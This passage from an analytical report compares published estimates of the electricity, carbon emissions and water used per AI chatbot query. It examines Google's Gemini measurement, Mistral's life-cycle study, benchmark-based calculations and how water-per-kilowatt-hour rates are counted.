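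In one benchmark, Llama 3.1 405B generates 3,662 tokens a second on a server with eight H100s. If the server draws 70 per cent of its maximum 10.2 kilowatts, or 7,140 watts, each token takes 1.95 joules. A 300-token reply then takes 585 joules, and with a PUE of 1.2 the total is 0.19 Wh. But another benchmark of the same model on the same kind of server, with inputs and replies of the same length, measured 2,050 tokens a second, which raises the total to 0.35 Wh. Using a measured speed removes the need to guess utilisation, but the estimate still depends on which benchmark you use.

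Oviedo and colleagues ran this calculation 10,000 times for each model, drawing the reply length, the power and the PUE at random from plausible ranges. The median reply was 300 tokens and the input was always 500. Pooling three models with more than 200 billion parameters, they got a median of 0.31 Wh, and half of all queries fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. That interval mostly reflects differences between queries and isn't a margin of error for the median.

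The agreement with Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh is weaker evidence than it looks. Both estimates assume H100 servers and rely on the same Microsoft measurements for the 70 per cent. Epoch AI also assumed a reply well above the typical length, whereas 0.31 Wh is a median. Oviedo and colleagues put the total for a billion queries at 0.73 GWh, a mean of 0.73 Wh each. Part of the difference from the median is a factor of 1.31 for electricity used outside the busy servers: 8 per cent for the daily rise and fall in traffic, 10 per cent for networking and 10 per cent for spare machines. Without that factor the mean is 0.56 Wh, nearly twice Epoch AI's figure.

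The estimates for the three models behind the median also differ widely. Oviedo and colleagues give 0.39 Wh for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.63 Wh for DeepSeek-R1, while the benchmark speeds for Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra work out at about 0.1 Wh. DeepSeek-R1 comes out highest, despite having by far the fewest active parameters, because ten H100s together produced only 900 to 1,300 tokens a second in its benchmark.

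LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a much faster DeepSeek system, built from twelve eight-chip H100 servers, with some servers reading inputs and others writing replies. Each input server processed 52,300 tokens a second, and each output server generated 22,300. At those speeds, a query with 500 input tokens and a 300-token reply uses about 0.055 Wh, a tenth of the figure from Oviedo and colleagues. Epoch AI's calculation, with 37 billion parameters and 300 tokens, gives 0.065 Wh.

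We can also turn each benchmark into a utilisation rate and compare it with Epoch AI's 10 per cent. The last column applies each benchmark's rate to Epoch AI's 500-token GPT-4o reply.

| Benchmark on H100 chips | Output tokens per second per chip | Implied utilisation | GPT-4o reply at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, faster run | 458 | 37% | 0.08 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 405B, slower run | 256 | 21% | 0.14 Wh |
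| DeepSeek, LMSYS | 2,788 | 21% | 0.14 Wh |
| DeepSeek-R1, used by Oviedo and colleagues | 130 | 1% | 3 Wh |

Three of the four rows suggest that 10 per cent is too low for a fully loaded server, so 0.3 Wh is too high. But real services have quiet hours and spare capacity, and many promise faster replies than a benchmark designed for maximum output, so some allowance for this is reasonable.

Everyone who wrote the Joule paper works for Microsoft, which Epoch AI describes as OpenAI's main supplier of computing power and which has an interest in a low estimate. Some of the paper's choices lower the estimate. It assumes servers are always busy, leaves the factor of 1.31 out of the headline figure, and holds speed constant for very long replies, although it acknowledges that speed falls. Using the slow DeepSeek benchmark raises the estimate. Because the paper uses public benchmarks, a reader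 who distrusts one input can replace it, which is not possible with a company's internal measurements.

They also conclude that well-known public estimates are 4 to 20 times too high. The upper end comes from comparing the IEA's 1.25 Wh for Mixtral with their own 0.06 Wh, and the lower end from comparing the IEA's 2.25 Wh for DeepSeek-R1 with their 0.63 Wh. They attribute the gap to tests run without batching or efficient serving software, which is a fair objection if the question is how much electricity a large commercial service uses. They include de Vries's 2.9 Wh in the same group, but the assumed reply length explains more of that excess.

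In *Energy use of AI inference*, Mytton considers the method useful for correcting bad per-query figures but notes that it doesn't cover every kind of AI work. It leaves out images, video and most of the extra computation for very long documents.

### Predicting energy from token counts

Both methods multiply the number of tokens in the reply by a fixed amount of energy per token. Several academic groups have tested whether this is accurate by running models themselves and measuring the energy used.

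For ordinary chat, you can estimate a query's energy by multiplying the energy per output token by the length of the reply. Wang and colleagues found that energy rose almost perfectly linearly with reply length, at 1.72 joules per token for one small model. The rule fails for short replies to long inputs, because processing the input takes the same energy however long the reply is. In one test by Vellaisamy and colleagues, with inputs of about 4,000 tokens, the energy per output token was 7.46 joules for a ten-token reply and 0.72 joules for a 512-token reply. Multiplying the second figure by ten tokens would give about a tenth of the short reply's true energy. *SweetSpot* (2026) reports the same pattern for models of 1 to 9 billion parameters on H100s, with the best efficiency at short to moderate inputs and medium-length replies.

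Oviedo and colleagues tested their shortcut of counting only output tokens. Including the 500 input tokens changed their median by 6.5 per cent. With 5,000 input tokens, the results split into two groups because the input dominated the electricity use of queries with short replies.

More detailed formulas are more accurate if the model's design is public. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues use features such as the number of layers and the way the model stores earlier tokens. Their formula's average error across 13 models on H100s was 12 per cent, about a third that of earlier formulas. They criticise Oviedo and colleagues' method because it needs new benchmarks for every model. Outsiders have neither the benchmarks nor the design for GPT-4o.

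The simplest version of the formula in *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses only a model's size and the token counts. A fuller version came within 5 to 27 per cent of measured values for models of 8 to 72 billion parameters, partly because Vartziotis and colleagues used the same measurement study to set the formula's adjustable factors. They count six operations per parameter where Epoch AI counts two, and they cover only the chip, but the two estimates are close. For a 70-billion-parameter model writing 500 tokens, they predict 0.17 Wh and cite a measurement of 0.18 Wh. Epoch AI's calculation gives 0.21 Wh, including the rest of the server and the cooling.

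### Predicting energy from response time

Response time is a tempting substitute for the missing data because anyone can time a commercial chatbot. Krupp, Banwari and colleagues (2026), in *This Is Taking Too Long*, tested this with two small Mistral models that they could run on their own chips and also buy as an online service. They sent the same 100 prompts to their own chips and to the service, compared the time per token, and concluded that Mistral's service behaved much like an H100. They then estimated the service's electricity use by multiplying its tokens by the energy per token on their own H100.

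The whole run of the 7-billion-parameter model came to 100 Wh when calculated from measured power, and 62 Wh when calculated from 90 per cent of the chip's rated power. The larger figure works out at 3.3 joules per token, so a 500-token reply would take 0.45 Wh. That is more than Epoch AI estimated for GPT-4o, which it assumed to have 14 times as many active parameters.

Their slow set-up probably explains this. They processed eight prompts at a time, and their H100 produced about 200 tokens a second. In the benchmarks that Oviedo and colleagues collected, each H100 running a model ten times as large produced about 1,800.

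Timing a reply shows how fast one user is served, but not how many users share the chip. *TokenJoule* (2026) similarly notes that models that predict running time are based on the slowest step, whereas energy depends on all the work done. Krupp and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one batch size and could not see how Mistral divides work among its chips. If Mistral served 80 people at once from a chip, at the same speed per person as their batch of eight, the timings would be the same but each reply would use roughly a tenth of the energy.

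## What have companies and laboratories measured, and what do their figures leave out?

A company that runs a chatbot can meter its own machines, which outsiders cannot do. In August 2025 Google became the first of the big AI companies to publish such a measurement along with its method. Crownhart (2025), in *In a first, Google has released data*, called it the most transparent estimate yet from any of them.

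### How Google measured a Gemini prompt

Elsworth and colleagues began by listing every language model that helps to answer prompts in the Gemini app, including the supporting models that classify prompts and decide where to send them. Google's records show which machines run each model, and the machines' power supplies show how much electricity they draw. For each model, the researchers added up the electricity over at least a day and divided by the number of prompts:

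$$E_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{\sum P \times t \times \text{PUE}}{Q}$$

Here $P$ is a machine's average power, $t$ is the time for which Google assigned the machine to the model, and $Q$ is the number of prompts the model served in that period. The assigned time includes hours when the machine was waiting for work, so the result needs no guess about utilisation. For the median text prompt in May 2025, the total was 0.24 Wh:

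| Part | Wh per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 | 58% |
| The host computer's processor and memory | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines kept ready | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 | 8% |

A prompt's total electricity use is about 1.7 times what the chips use, so outsiders can scale up a chip-only measurement by that ratio. The multiplier depends on the data centre, however. Google's data centres average a PUE of 1.09, and the same prompt would take about 40 per cent more electricity in one with the worldwide average of 1.56.

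Google's narrower, benchmark-style figure is 0.10 Wh. Counting only the chips reduces the 0.24 Wh figure to 0.14 Wh, and including only the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt reduces it to 0.10 Wh. The last two figures count the same equipment, so even within one company the best sites use about 30 per cent less chip energy per prompt than the average.

Like most estimates, the 0.24 Wh leaves out training and the user's own device, and it covers only text prompts. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, welcomes the study but notes that Google did not publish the energy used by its heaviest prompts, such as the 99th percentile, or the energy per token. It's hard to compare Gemini with anything else without knowing the length of the reply. The 0.24 Wh works out to 2.9 joules per token if the median reply has 300 tokens, but 1.2 if it has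 717, the average that Chung and colleagues found for chat.

The measurement relies on Google's internal records, so nobody outside the company can check it, and Google has an interest in reporting a low number. The result is close to independent bottom-up estimates of around 0.3 Wh, which makes a large error less likely, although those estimates are for other companies' models running on other chips.

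### Which prompt is the median?

Google measures the energy use of machines that handle many prompts at once, so it cannot calculate an ordinary median, which requires the energy of every prompt. Elsworth and colleagues instead calculated the average energy per prompt for each model and ranked the models from lowest to highest. They then counted prompts up the ranking until they reached half of the total. The published median is the average for the model that served this middle prompt.

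Suppose, using invented numbers, that a small model serves 60 per cent of prompts at an average of 0.24 Wh, a larger one serves 30 per cent at 1 Wh, and a third serves 10 per cent at 5 Wh. The middle prompt belongs to the small model, so the "median" is that model's average, 0.24 Wh. The mean is 0.6 × 0.24 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 5, or about 0.94 Wh. A billion prompts would therefore use about 940 MWh, but multiplying the median by a billion would give 240 MWh.

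Google's real mix of models is unknown, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than this. Its direction is fairly clear, because Elsworth and colleagues say they avoided the mean because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy. Some of those prompts have very many tokens, and others go to models on underused machines.

For a single median prompt, the 0.24 Wh figure may instead be too high, because the small model's average includes its longest conversations.

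The method can also produce sudden jumps. If the small model's share in the example fell from 60 to 45 per cent and the larger one took over those prompts, the "median" would rise from 0.24 to 1 Wh, while the mean would rise only from 0.94 to 1.06 Wh. The published figure would increase about fourfold when electricity use had risen by 12 per cent.

Google compared its median prompt to watching television for less than nine seconds. The Decoder called this "classic PR" because almost nobody sends just one request and the real impact comes from billions of prompts a day. The comparison is accurate for one text prompt, and a person can multiply it by the number of short questions they ask each day. It can't be scaled up to Google's total because of how Google calculated the median.

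### One prompt, two carbon figures

Google reports 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent for the median prompt. Of this, 0.023 grams come from electricity and 0.010 grams mostly from making the hardware. The electricity part is 0.24 watt-hours multiplied by a market-based figure of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. Market-based accounting gives a company credit for the clean power it buys, even when the power that reaches its data centres comes from a gas plant. Location-based accounting ignores these purchases and uses the average emissions of the local grids, 345 grams per kilowatt-hour in Google's case.

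$$0.24\ \text{Wh} \times 0.094\ \text{g/Wh} = 0.023\ \text{g} \qquad 0.24\ \text{Wh} \times 0.345\ \text{g/Wh} = 0.083\ \text{g}$$

The location-based figure is 3.7 times as high as the market-based one for the same prompt on the same machines. Including hardware emissions brings the market-based total to 0.033 grams and the location-based total to 0.093 grams.

The market-based figure makes sense if the company's contracts pay for wind and solar farms that nobody would otherwise have built. In *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI*, the consultancy Carbone 4 says it thinks current accounting rules for green electricity do little to speed up the shift away from fossil fuels. *Not greenwashing, but still…*, a critique of the technology companies' 2025 sustainability reports, describes accounting methods that favour the best case, with less flattering figures in appendices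 and footnotes. Google's researchers give both emission factors in their paper, so a reader can redo the calculation, but they use only the lower one for their results.

Google's yearly results also depend on which emissions are counted and how. Brandt (2026), in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, announced that Google had cut its operational emissions by 2 per cent in 2025. On the same day, Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reported that the company's electricity use and greenhouse gas emissions had reached record levels. Both can be true because operational emissions exclude those of suppliers, such as chip factories, and buying clean power can lower operational emissions while electricity use rises.

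The location of the data centre can matter more than the accounting method. *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more*, published in October 2026 by the small Swedish provider Berget AI, gives location-based emissions for a typical request to the open model Kimi K3 on identical hardware. They were 0.4 grams in Sweden, 1.6 in Ireland, 2.5 in Germany and 3.2 in Texas. If electricity in Texas caused 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, like the grids that supply Google, 3.2 grams would mean about 9 Wh per request. That is far above Google's median, but Kimi K3 is a very large model and Berget AI's requests may be much longer than a chat message.

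### The 33-fold fall

Elsworth and colleagues also report that the median prompt's energy fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025. Since the May 2025 figure was 0.24 Wh, the May 2024 figure would be about 8 Wh (33 × 0.24), nearly three times the 3 Wh that many people now dismiss as a gross exaggeration.

Elsworth and colleagues report a 47-fold fall in emissions from electricity, which implies 1.08 grams in May 2024. Dividing that by the 135 grams per kilowatt-hour that Google used for that period again gives 8 Wh.

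| Median Gemini prompt | May 2024 | May 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 7.9 Wh | 0.24 Wh | 33-fold |
| Carbon from electricity, market-based | 1.07 g | 0.023 g | 47-fold |
| Carbon from electricity, location-based | 2.9 g | 0.083 g | 35-fold |

The last row uses Google's own grid averages of 366 and 345 grams per kilowatt-hour. Energy fell 33-fold, and carbon fell further, almost entirely because of the credit for clean-power purchases, since the grids became only 6 per cent cleaner. Google's total carbon, including hardware, fell 44-fold.

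Google attributes a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to better use of its machines, which multiply to about 32. Some of the causes it lists can explain a fall within a single year, such as training smaller models to imitate larger ones, storing numbers with fewer bits, and moving models between machines as demand changes. Others can't, because their gains took many years. These include the Transformer, the 2017 design behind practically all language models, which Gemini was already using in 2024, and a new Google chip that is 30 times as efficient as the company's first publicly available one.

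Google's median also depends on which model served the middle prompt. If that was a large model in May 2024 and a small one a year later, the median would have dropped sharply even if neither model had become more efficient. Google's factor of 23 for better models doesn't separate the switch to a smaller model from gains in efficiency. Switching most users to a smaller model does save electricity, and Google says the quality of replies improved over the same period. But the fleet's average may have fallen by much less than 33-fold.

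We also can't conclude from the 8 Wh that ChatGPT used as much in 2024, because OpenAI had different models, chips and traffic. But several watt-hours per prompt was realistic for at least one major chatbot that year. We can't assume the 33-fold fall continued either. Another year like it would have brought the median prompt down to 0.007 Wh by May 2026, and Google has published no such figure. The highlights of Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) include no new energy figure per prompt, and according to The Heart of Tech's *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*, the report repeats the 33-fold and 44-fold falls. The 0.24 Wh is therefore a figure for May 2025, not for the models people use now.

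### Altman's 0.34 Wh

Altman gave his figure for the average ChatGPT query in a bracketed aside in a blog post (quoted in Willison, 2025), two months before Google's study. He gave no method. Elsworth and colleagues object that without a measurement boundary, nobody can tell which parts of the system the figure includes or compare it with others.

If Altman's average of 0.34 Wh is the mean over all queries, a billion messages a day would use 340 MWh, but if he meant a typical query, the total could be several times higher. If OpenAI counted only the chips, as most benchmarks do, Google's multiplier of 1.7 would raise the figure to about 0.6 Wh. Altman also didn't specify whether the average includes images or the long calculations of reasoning models.

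In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Mytton welcomed the company's figure but wrote that it left out a lot. He also described it as several orders of magnitude below most media estimates. The most common of those estimates, 3 Wh, is about nine times the company's figure, a difference of roughly one order of magnitude.

The figure is plausible, since it is close to Epoch AI's estimate from four months earlier, but OpenAI, the only organisation with the records, has never backed it up. OpenAI's *Environmental Impact of AI* (2025), a page for teachers and students updated in June 2026, doesn't mention the figure. The page cites Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh instead and acknowledges that OpenAI has not yet published its own energy benchmarks for models like GPT-4.

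### Mistral's life-cycle study

In July 2025, the French company Mistral AI published *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI*, a life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from the making of its hardware onwards. Mistral carried it out with Carbone 4 and the French environment agency ADEME, and two other consultancies reviewed it. According to the study, a 400-token reply from Mistral's assistant, Le Chat, accounts for 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 45 millilitres of water.

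Mistral's carbon figure is about 35 times Google's, partly because Mistral used location-based emissions. It is still 12 times Google's location-based figure of 0.093 grams, which also includes hardware. The remaining gap could come from a larger model, longer replies, less efficient chips, dirtier grids or a higher allowance for manufacturing, but Mistral's publication doesn't contain enough detail to tell them apart.

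Electricity use is the most important missing number. If all 1.14 grams came from electricity at 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, the reply would use 3.3 Wh, and at 100 grams per kilowatt-hour it would use 11 Wh. If some of the 1.14 grams came from manufacturing, both results would be lower. *Mistral’s new “environmental audit” shows how much AI is hurting the planet* reports that Sasha Luccioni, then at the AI company Hugging Face, called the study "a great first step" but criticised it for omitting data on energy use and important details about the method.

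Epoch AI's formula gives a rough check on Mistral's figure. If the model in the study, Mistral Large 2, uses all 123 billion of its parameters for every token, a 400-token reply should take about 0.29 Wh, which would cause 0.1 grams of emissions at 345 grams per kilowatt-hour. Mistral's figure is 11 times as high. Its chips may be much less busy than the formula assumes, or manufacturing may account for a large part of the total. Mistral AI describes the hardware's share as significant, but had to approximate it because chip makers publish so little. It calls the whole study a first approximation.

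The study also includes training, which Google left out. Mistral reports 20,400 tonnes for training, but describes this as the total after 18 months of use, so some of it may come from answering queries. At 1.14 grams per 400-token reply, 20,400 tonnes is equivalent to about 18 billion replies. Including training would therefore double the figure per reply if the model writes 18 billion of them in its lifetime, but add only a tenth if it writes 180 billion.

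### Measurements in the laboratory

Researchers can directly measure the electricity a model uses if its developer lets anyone download it, but the result depends heavily on how they choose to run it.

Luccioni and two co-authors ran BLOOM, the open research model that used about 4 Wh per request, for 18 days. They recorded the energy used by the chips, processors and memory with a program called CodeCarbon. The machines drew about 2.1 kilowatts on average and received one request every 6.7 seconds. Multiplying the two gives about 4 Wh per request. With twice as many requests, the machines would have drawn somewhat more power, but the energy per request would probably have fallen a good deal, because the energy used while waiting would have been spread over more of them.

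In 2023, Samsi and colleagues measured about 0.3 Wh per response for a 65-billion-parameter Llama model, a result which Elsworth and colleagues cite. BLOOM is 2.7 times as large but used 13 times as much energy per request.

AI Energy Score is one of two newer projects that have tried to make such measurements comparable. Luccioni created it with Boris Gamazaychikov, then at the software company Salesforce. According to Sustainable Brands' *New AI Energy Score Helps Users Rein in Its Negative Impacts*, it covers 166 models and ten tasks, and rates each model from one to five stars, like the energy label on a fridge. Every model runs on the same type of chip, an H100, and answers one query at a time. This keeps the test simple and fair between models, but no large commercial service works that way, and Elsworth and colleagues expect this setup to raise the energy per query.

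ML.ENERGY, a benchmark from the University of Michigan, measures energy use under conditions like those of a busy service. Chung and colleagues send a model requests until its batch is as full as it will get, then divide the energy used during this steady period by the number of tokens produced. This is closer to how companies run chatbots, but it leaves out the energy a real service uses during quiet hours and on spare machines. It also counts only the AI chips, which Chung and colleagues put at 50 to 70 per cent of a data centre's power. Google's figure of 58 per cent is within that range.

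Two existing measurement methods gave energy figures that differed by a factor of six for the same model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Elsworth and colleagues report these as about 580 and 3,600 prompts per kilowatt-hour, or 1.7 and 0.28 Wh per prompt. Batching could explain most of the difference, since Chung and colleagues found that larger batches cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. The higher energy figure is more relevant to someone who runs the model for their own use on a rented chip, and the lower one to a service with many users.

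Google's researchers think such tests still overstate the energy commercial chatbots use, because companies batch queries more efficiently and the open models that researchers can test are probably not the most efficient ones. Oviedo and colleagues make the same argument about batching. Outsiders cannot easily check either claim. A company could settle the matter for its own models by submitting them to a public test, and AI Energy Score has a secure option that keeps closed models secret. Hugging Face's *AI Models Hiding Their Energy Footprint?* reports that no provider of closed models had used that option.

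### The argument over disclosure

Luccioni and colleagues argue that the shortage of data is a cause of misinformation. People want numbers, so rough estimates circulate without their caveats, as happened to de Vries's estimate of 2.9 Wh. They also note that developers have become less open about environmental impact as their models have grown. By this argument, a company that complains about exaggerated estimates could end the problem by publishing its own figures.

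Users and buyers also need the figures to choose between products. Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) found that no AI company had published a comparison of its own models' energy use. In The Regulatory Review's *Why Responsible AI Growth Depends on Industry Transparency* (2026), the scholars Vandenbergh, Thorpe and Gilligan find it plausible that AI saves energy by doing some office tasks, such as coding, faster. But they note that until companies release the data, nobody can know whether a programmer in an air-conditioned office uses more electricity than a model doing the same job.

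The companies rarely defend secrecy in principle. Google's researchers suggest that the lack of agreed methods may have held others back from publishing figures, and Mistral also complains of this lack. OpenAI says it is working with researchers and policymakers on better industry standards. In Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026), Amazon's chief sustainability officer, Kara Hurst, says that every company building data centres should disclose its footprint and that she would like a single standard for doing so. In the same article, Alex de Vries-Gao ranks Amazon last of four large technology companies for transparency, partly because it doesn't disclose its electricity use.

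The lack of a standard is a weak reason for publishing nothing. Google and Mistral each chose what to count, explained that choice and published a result, so readers can partly convert between the two figures. Altman's figure would have been far more useful with two sentences about what it included.

Commercial secrecy is a stronger reason. Gamazaychikov told Axios that companies are reluctant to share because they compete with one another and many are publicly traded. A rival who knows a model's energy per token and which chips the company uses can also run Epoch AI's calculation backwards to estimate the model's size and running cost. A median over many models reveals much less, which may be one reason Google published one instead of a figure for each model.

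No law requires companies to report many of these figures, according to Axios. In March 2026, US Senator Markey and Representative Beyer introduced a bill that would make data centres report their environmental effects (Fowler, Almatov and Fein, 2026, *Vals Environmental Impacts Report*). In July the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on technology companies to publish the full footprint of their data centres. Gamazaychikov expected no regulation soon and thought that pressure from business customers would achieve more.

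He and Luccioni have since tried to work around the secrecy. In September 2026 their firm, Sustainable AI Group, released CLEER, a method for estimating the energy use of closed models. According to the firm's *CLEER Dashboard*, the researchers measure open models on known hardware, find those that perform most like a closed model, and use their energy per token as a guide. They ran more than 2,400 tests. Heatmap reports that larger models such as Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's Sol were estimated to use nearly four times as much energy as the same companies' smaller models, Haiku and Terra.

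These are estimates that assume a closed model runs much like the most similar open model. If a company batches far more users per chip than the tests did, CLEER's figure will be too high. Gamazaychikov told Heatmap he hopes any company that thinks the results are wrong will "prove it with some actual data". His firm has a commercial interest, since it advises companies on AI's environmental impact and offers them CLEER's detailed figures for their carbon accounts.

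By default, the dashboard assumes that the data centre's electricity comes from on-site gas generators emitting 640 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, and that its PUE is 1.45. Users can change both assumptions. With the defaults, emissions per kilowatt-hour are nearly seven times Google's market-based figure.

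## Why do figures for water per query differ so much?

Microsoft estimates that cooling for a typical query takes at most 0.067 millilitres of water, while Mistral reports 45 millilitres for one reply, almost 700 times as much. Both could be right, because published estimates use different values for the electricity per query and the water per kilowatt-hour. The total alone doesn't show which value made it large or small.

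### A bottle of water for 10 to 50 replies

Li and colleagues published the best-known estimate in 2023 and later revised it. They estimated that GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, consumes 500 millilitres of water for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length responses, depending on when and where it runs. That is 10 to 50 millilitres per response, and the high end is a tenth of the popular claim of a 500-millilitre bottle per email.

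The revised version starts from 4 Wh of server electricity per reply. It bases on-site water use on Microsoft's American data centres, with a WUE of 0.55 litres per kWh and a PUE of 1.17. For water used at power plants, it uses the US average of 3.14 litres per kWh.

$$4\ \text{Wh} \times (0.55 + 1.17 \times 3.14)\ \text{L/kWh} = 4 \times 4.2 \approx 17\ \text{mL}$$

At about 17 millilitres per reply, a bottle of water covers about 30 replies. Cooling the data centre accounts for 2.2 of the 17 millilitres, and power plants account for the other 14.7, or 87 per cent.

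The same 4 Wh uses very different amounts of water elsewhere. A bottle lasts for 70 replies in Ireland (1.8 litres per kWh), which is beyond the range in the claim, and 10.5 replies in Washington State (11.9 litres per kWh). Washington gets most of its electricity from hydropower dams, so the "10" in "10 to 50" depends largely on how Li and colleagues count the water that evaporates from reservoirs.

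The first version of the estimate by Li and colleagues left out the water used by hydropower. It assumed 3.96 Wh per reply, a PUE of 1.2, 1.8 litres of water per kWh for other power plants, and 0.5 to 5 litres per kWh for cooling. Those inputs give 10.5 to 28 millilitres per reply, or 18 to 48 replies per 500-millilitre bottle, which they rounded to 20 to 50 questions and answers.

The electricity figure is the most outdated input. The 3.96 Wh in the first version is exactly what the research model BLOOM used per request, running without batching. Li and colleagues defend 4 Wh as cautious, citing about 10 Wh for a medium-sized request to Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and 16 Wh for Falcon, a model about as large as GPT-3. Both ran on modern servers that had to meet response-time targets. But Google's researchers collected two benchmark results for the similar Llama 3.1 70B, 0.28 and 1.7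 Wh, so 10 Wh looks high for a busy service. Replacing 4 Wh with 0.3 Wh, and changing nothing else, gives 1.3 millilitres per reply and about 400 replies per bottle.

The original claim may still have been about right for its time. Google's reported 33-fold improvement implies that the median Gemini prompt used 7.9 Wh in May 2024. At Google's cooling rate and the US average water use for power plants, that prompt would have consumed about 33 millilitres of water, within the range of 10 to 50. People who quote the range today are mostly relying on old electricity figures.

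### What goes into the litres per kilowatt-hour

The on-site part depends on the cooling equipment and the weather. Li and colleagues' first version approximates the WUE of a commercial cooling tower with a formula:

$$\text{WUE} = \frac{S}{S-1}\left(0.00006\,T^3 - 0.01\,T^2 + 0.61\,T - 10.4\right)$$

$S$ is the number of times the tower recirculates its water before discharging it. $T$ is the outdoor wet-bulb temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, which is the lowest temperature that evaporation can cool the air to. It rises with heat and humidity. When $S$ is 5, the formula gives 2.3 litres per kWh at a wet-bulb temperature of 40°F (4°C) and 4.9 at 70°F (21°C). So the same servers doing the same work can use about twice as much cooling water in summer as in winter.

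Real data centres vary more than that. Li and colleagues cite an estimate of 3.8 litres per kWh for an average site and 5.2 for some, compared with Google's 1.15 and Microsoft's 0.55. A closed-loop system that evaporates nothing has a WUE of zero. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) examines the resources used to develop language models in a data centre with such a system. It estimates that the work consumed 15.9 million litres of water, all of it at power plants, so water use was strictly proportional to electricity use.

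The off-site part is an average over the power plants on the grid, weighted by how much electricity each kind supplies. For American plants, Li and colleagues' first version lists these consumption rates:

| Source of electricity | Litres per kWh |
|---|---|
| Wind and solar | 0 |
| Natural gas | 1.1 |
| Coal | 1.7 |
| Nuclear | 2.3 |
| Hydropower, with evaporation | 68 |
| Hydropower, without evaporation | 0 |

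Hydropower has a large effect on a grid's average water use per kWh, even where it supplies little of the electricity. Suppose a grid gets 5 per cent of its power from dams that use 68 litres per kWh and the rest from plants that average 1.8 litres. The dams add 3.4 litres to the average and everything else adds 1.7.

Even for one country, estimates of average water use per kWh differ. Li and colleagues use 3.14 litres per kWh for the United States, but note that a 2024 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report on American data centres gives 4.35, which would raise their 17 millilitres to 23. Meta's reported water and electricity totals work out at 3.70 litres per kWh worldwide. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) uses a range of 1.8 to 4.0 for cooling and power plants together, just below the 4.2 in the bottle calculation.

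*Scout* (2026), which describes a game for teaching programmers about AI's energy and water use, warns against counting power plants' water use twice, since some published water usage effectiveness (WUE) figures already include it.

### The same query at five water rates

To separate the two causes, we can hold the electricity at 0.3 Wh and change only the litres per kilowatt-hour.

| What the rate counts | Litres per kWh | Millilitres per query | Queries per half-litre bottle |
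|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling only, closed loop | 0 | 0 | no limit |
| Cooling only, Google's average | 1.15 | 0.35 | 1,400 |
| Cooling and power plants, US average | 4.2 | 1.3 | 400 |
| Power plants only, UN University's world average | 10 | 3 | 170 |
| Power plants only, Brazil's grid | 29 | 9 | 60 |

The table uses 0.3 Wh for both the servers' electricity and the whole building's. Using separate figures would raise the last two rows by 10 to 20 per cent, which is small compared with the differences between rows.

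These results differ because they measure different things, and none of them is wrong. The first two count water that evaporates at the data centre. The third adds water that evaporates at American power plants. The last two are based on electricity generation in the whole world and in one country with many dams.

Li and colleagues' figure of 17 millilitres is about 65 times Google's 0.26 because they assume 18 times as much server electricity per reply (4 Wh against 0.22) and count 3.7 times as much water per kilowatt-hour (4.2 litres against 1.15). Most of the gap therefore comes from electricity, although the public argument has mostly been about what to count as water.

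### Why the UN University's rate is so high

*Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), published in June by the United Nations University's water institute, puts the water footprint of data centres' electricity at 4.5 trillion litres for 2025. Dividing by the 448 terawatt-hours that data centres used gives about 10 litres per kWh. The report's totals for training GPT-4 and for generating an image give almost the same rate. This rate covers only the water used to generate electricity, not the water used for cooling at the data centre.

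The world average of ten litres per kWh is about three times Li and colleagues' rate for the United States, but the two figures don't conflict much. Aczel and colleagues list the United States among the data-centre hubs whose electricity uses 43 to 66 per cent less water than the world average, or 3.4 to 5.6 litres per kWh. Most of the difference comes from other countries' power plants, especially dams and plants that burn crops or wood.

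A dam turns a stretch of river into a lake with a much larger surface, from which more water evaporates. Dividing that evaporation by the electricity the dam produces gives a high number of litres per kWh, which varies widely with the climate and the shape of the lake. Brazil, where hydropower dominates the grid, averages about 29 litres per kWh, 191 per cent above the world average. Sweden averages about 21 litres, 110 per cent above the world average.

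Bioenergy differs even more from fossil fuels. Aczel and colleagues put its water footprint at more than 30 times that of coal. Plants lose water through their leaves as they grow, and this method counts that water toward the electricity's footprint.

The case for counting reservoir evaporation is that farmers and towns downstream can't use the water that evaporates. If the dam was built to generate power, the loss is part of the water used to produce that power. Leaving it out would make a grid that depends on dams in a hot, dry region appear to use hardly any water.

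Attributing all of a reservoir's evaporation to electricity overstates electricity's share, because many reservoirs also store water for irrigation and towns or control floods. Some of the water would have evaporated from the river and its banks without the dam. Evaporation also depends on the lake's surface and the weather, so it stays about the same whether or not a data centre buys the power. If a gas plant supplies the extra electricity for a new query, the extra water is nearer 1 litre per kWh than 29. Similarly, much of the water counted for bioenergy is rain that would have fallen on the same field and fed some other plant.

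Whether to count evaporation from dams should depend on the question. There is good reason to include it when estimating how much water the world's electricity consumes, ideally after assigning a fair share of it to irrigation and flood control. An estimate of the difference one more query makes should mostly leave out existing dams. But if growing demand leads a country to build new dams, the evaporation from those is a consequence of the demand.

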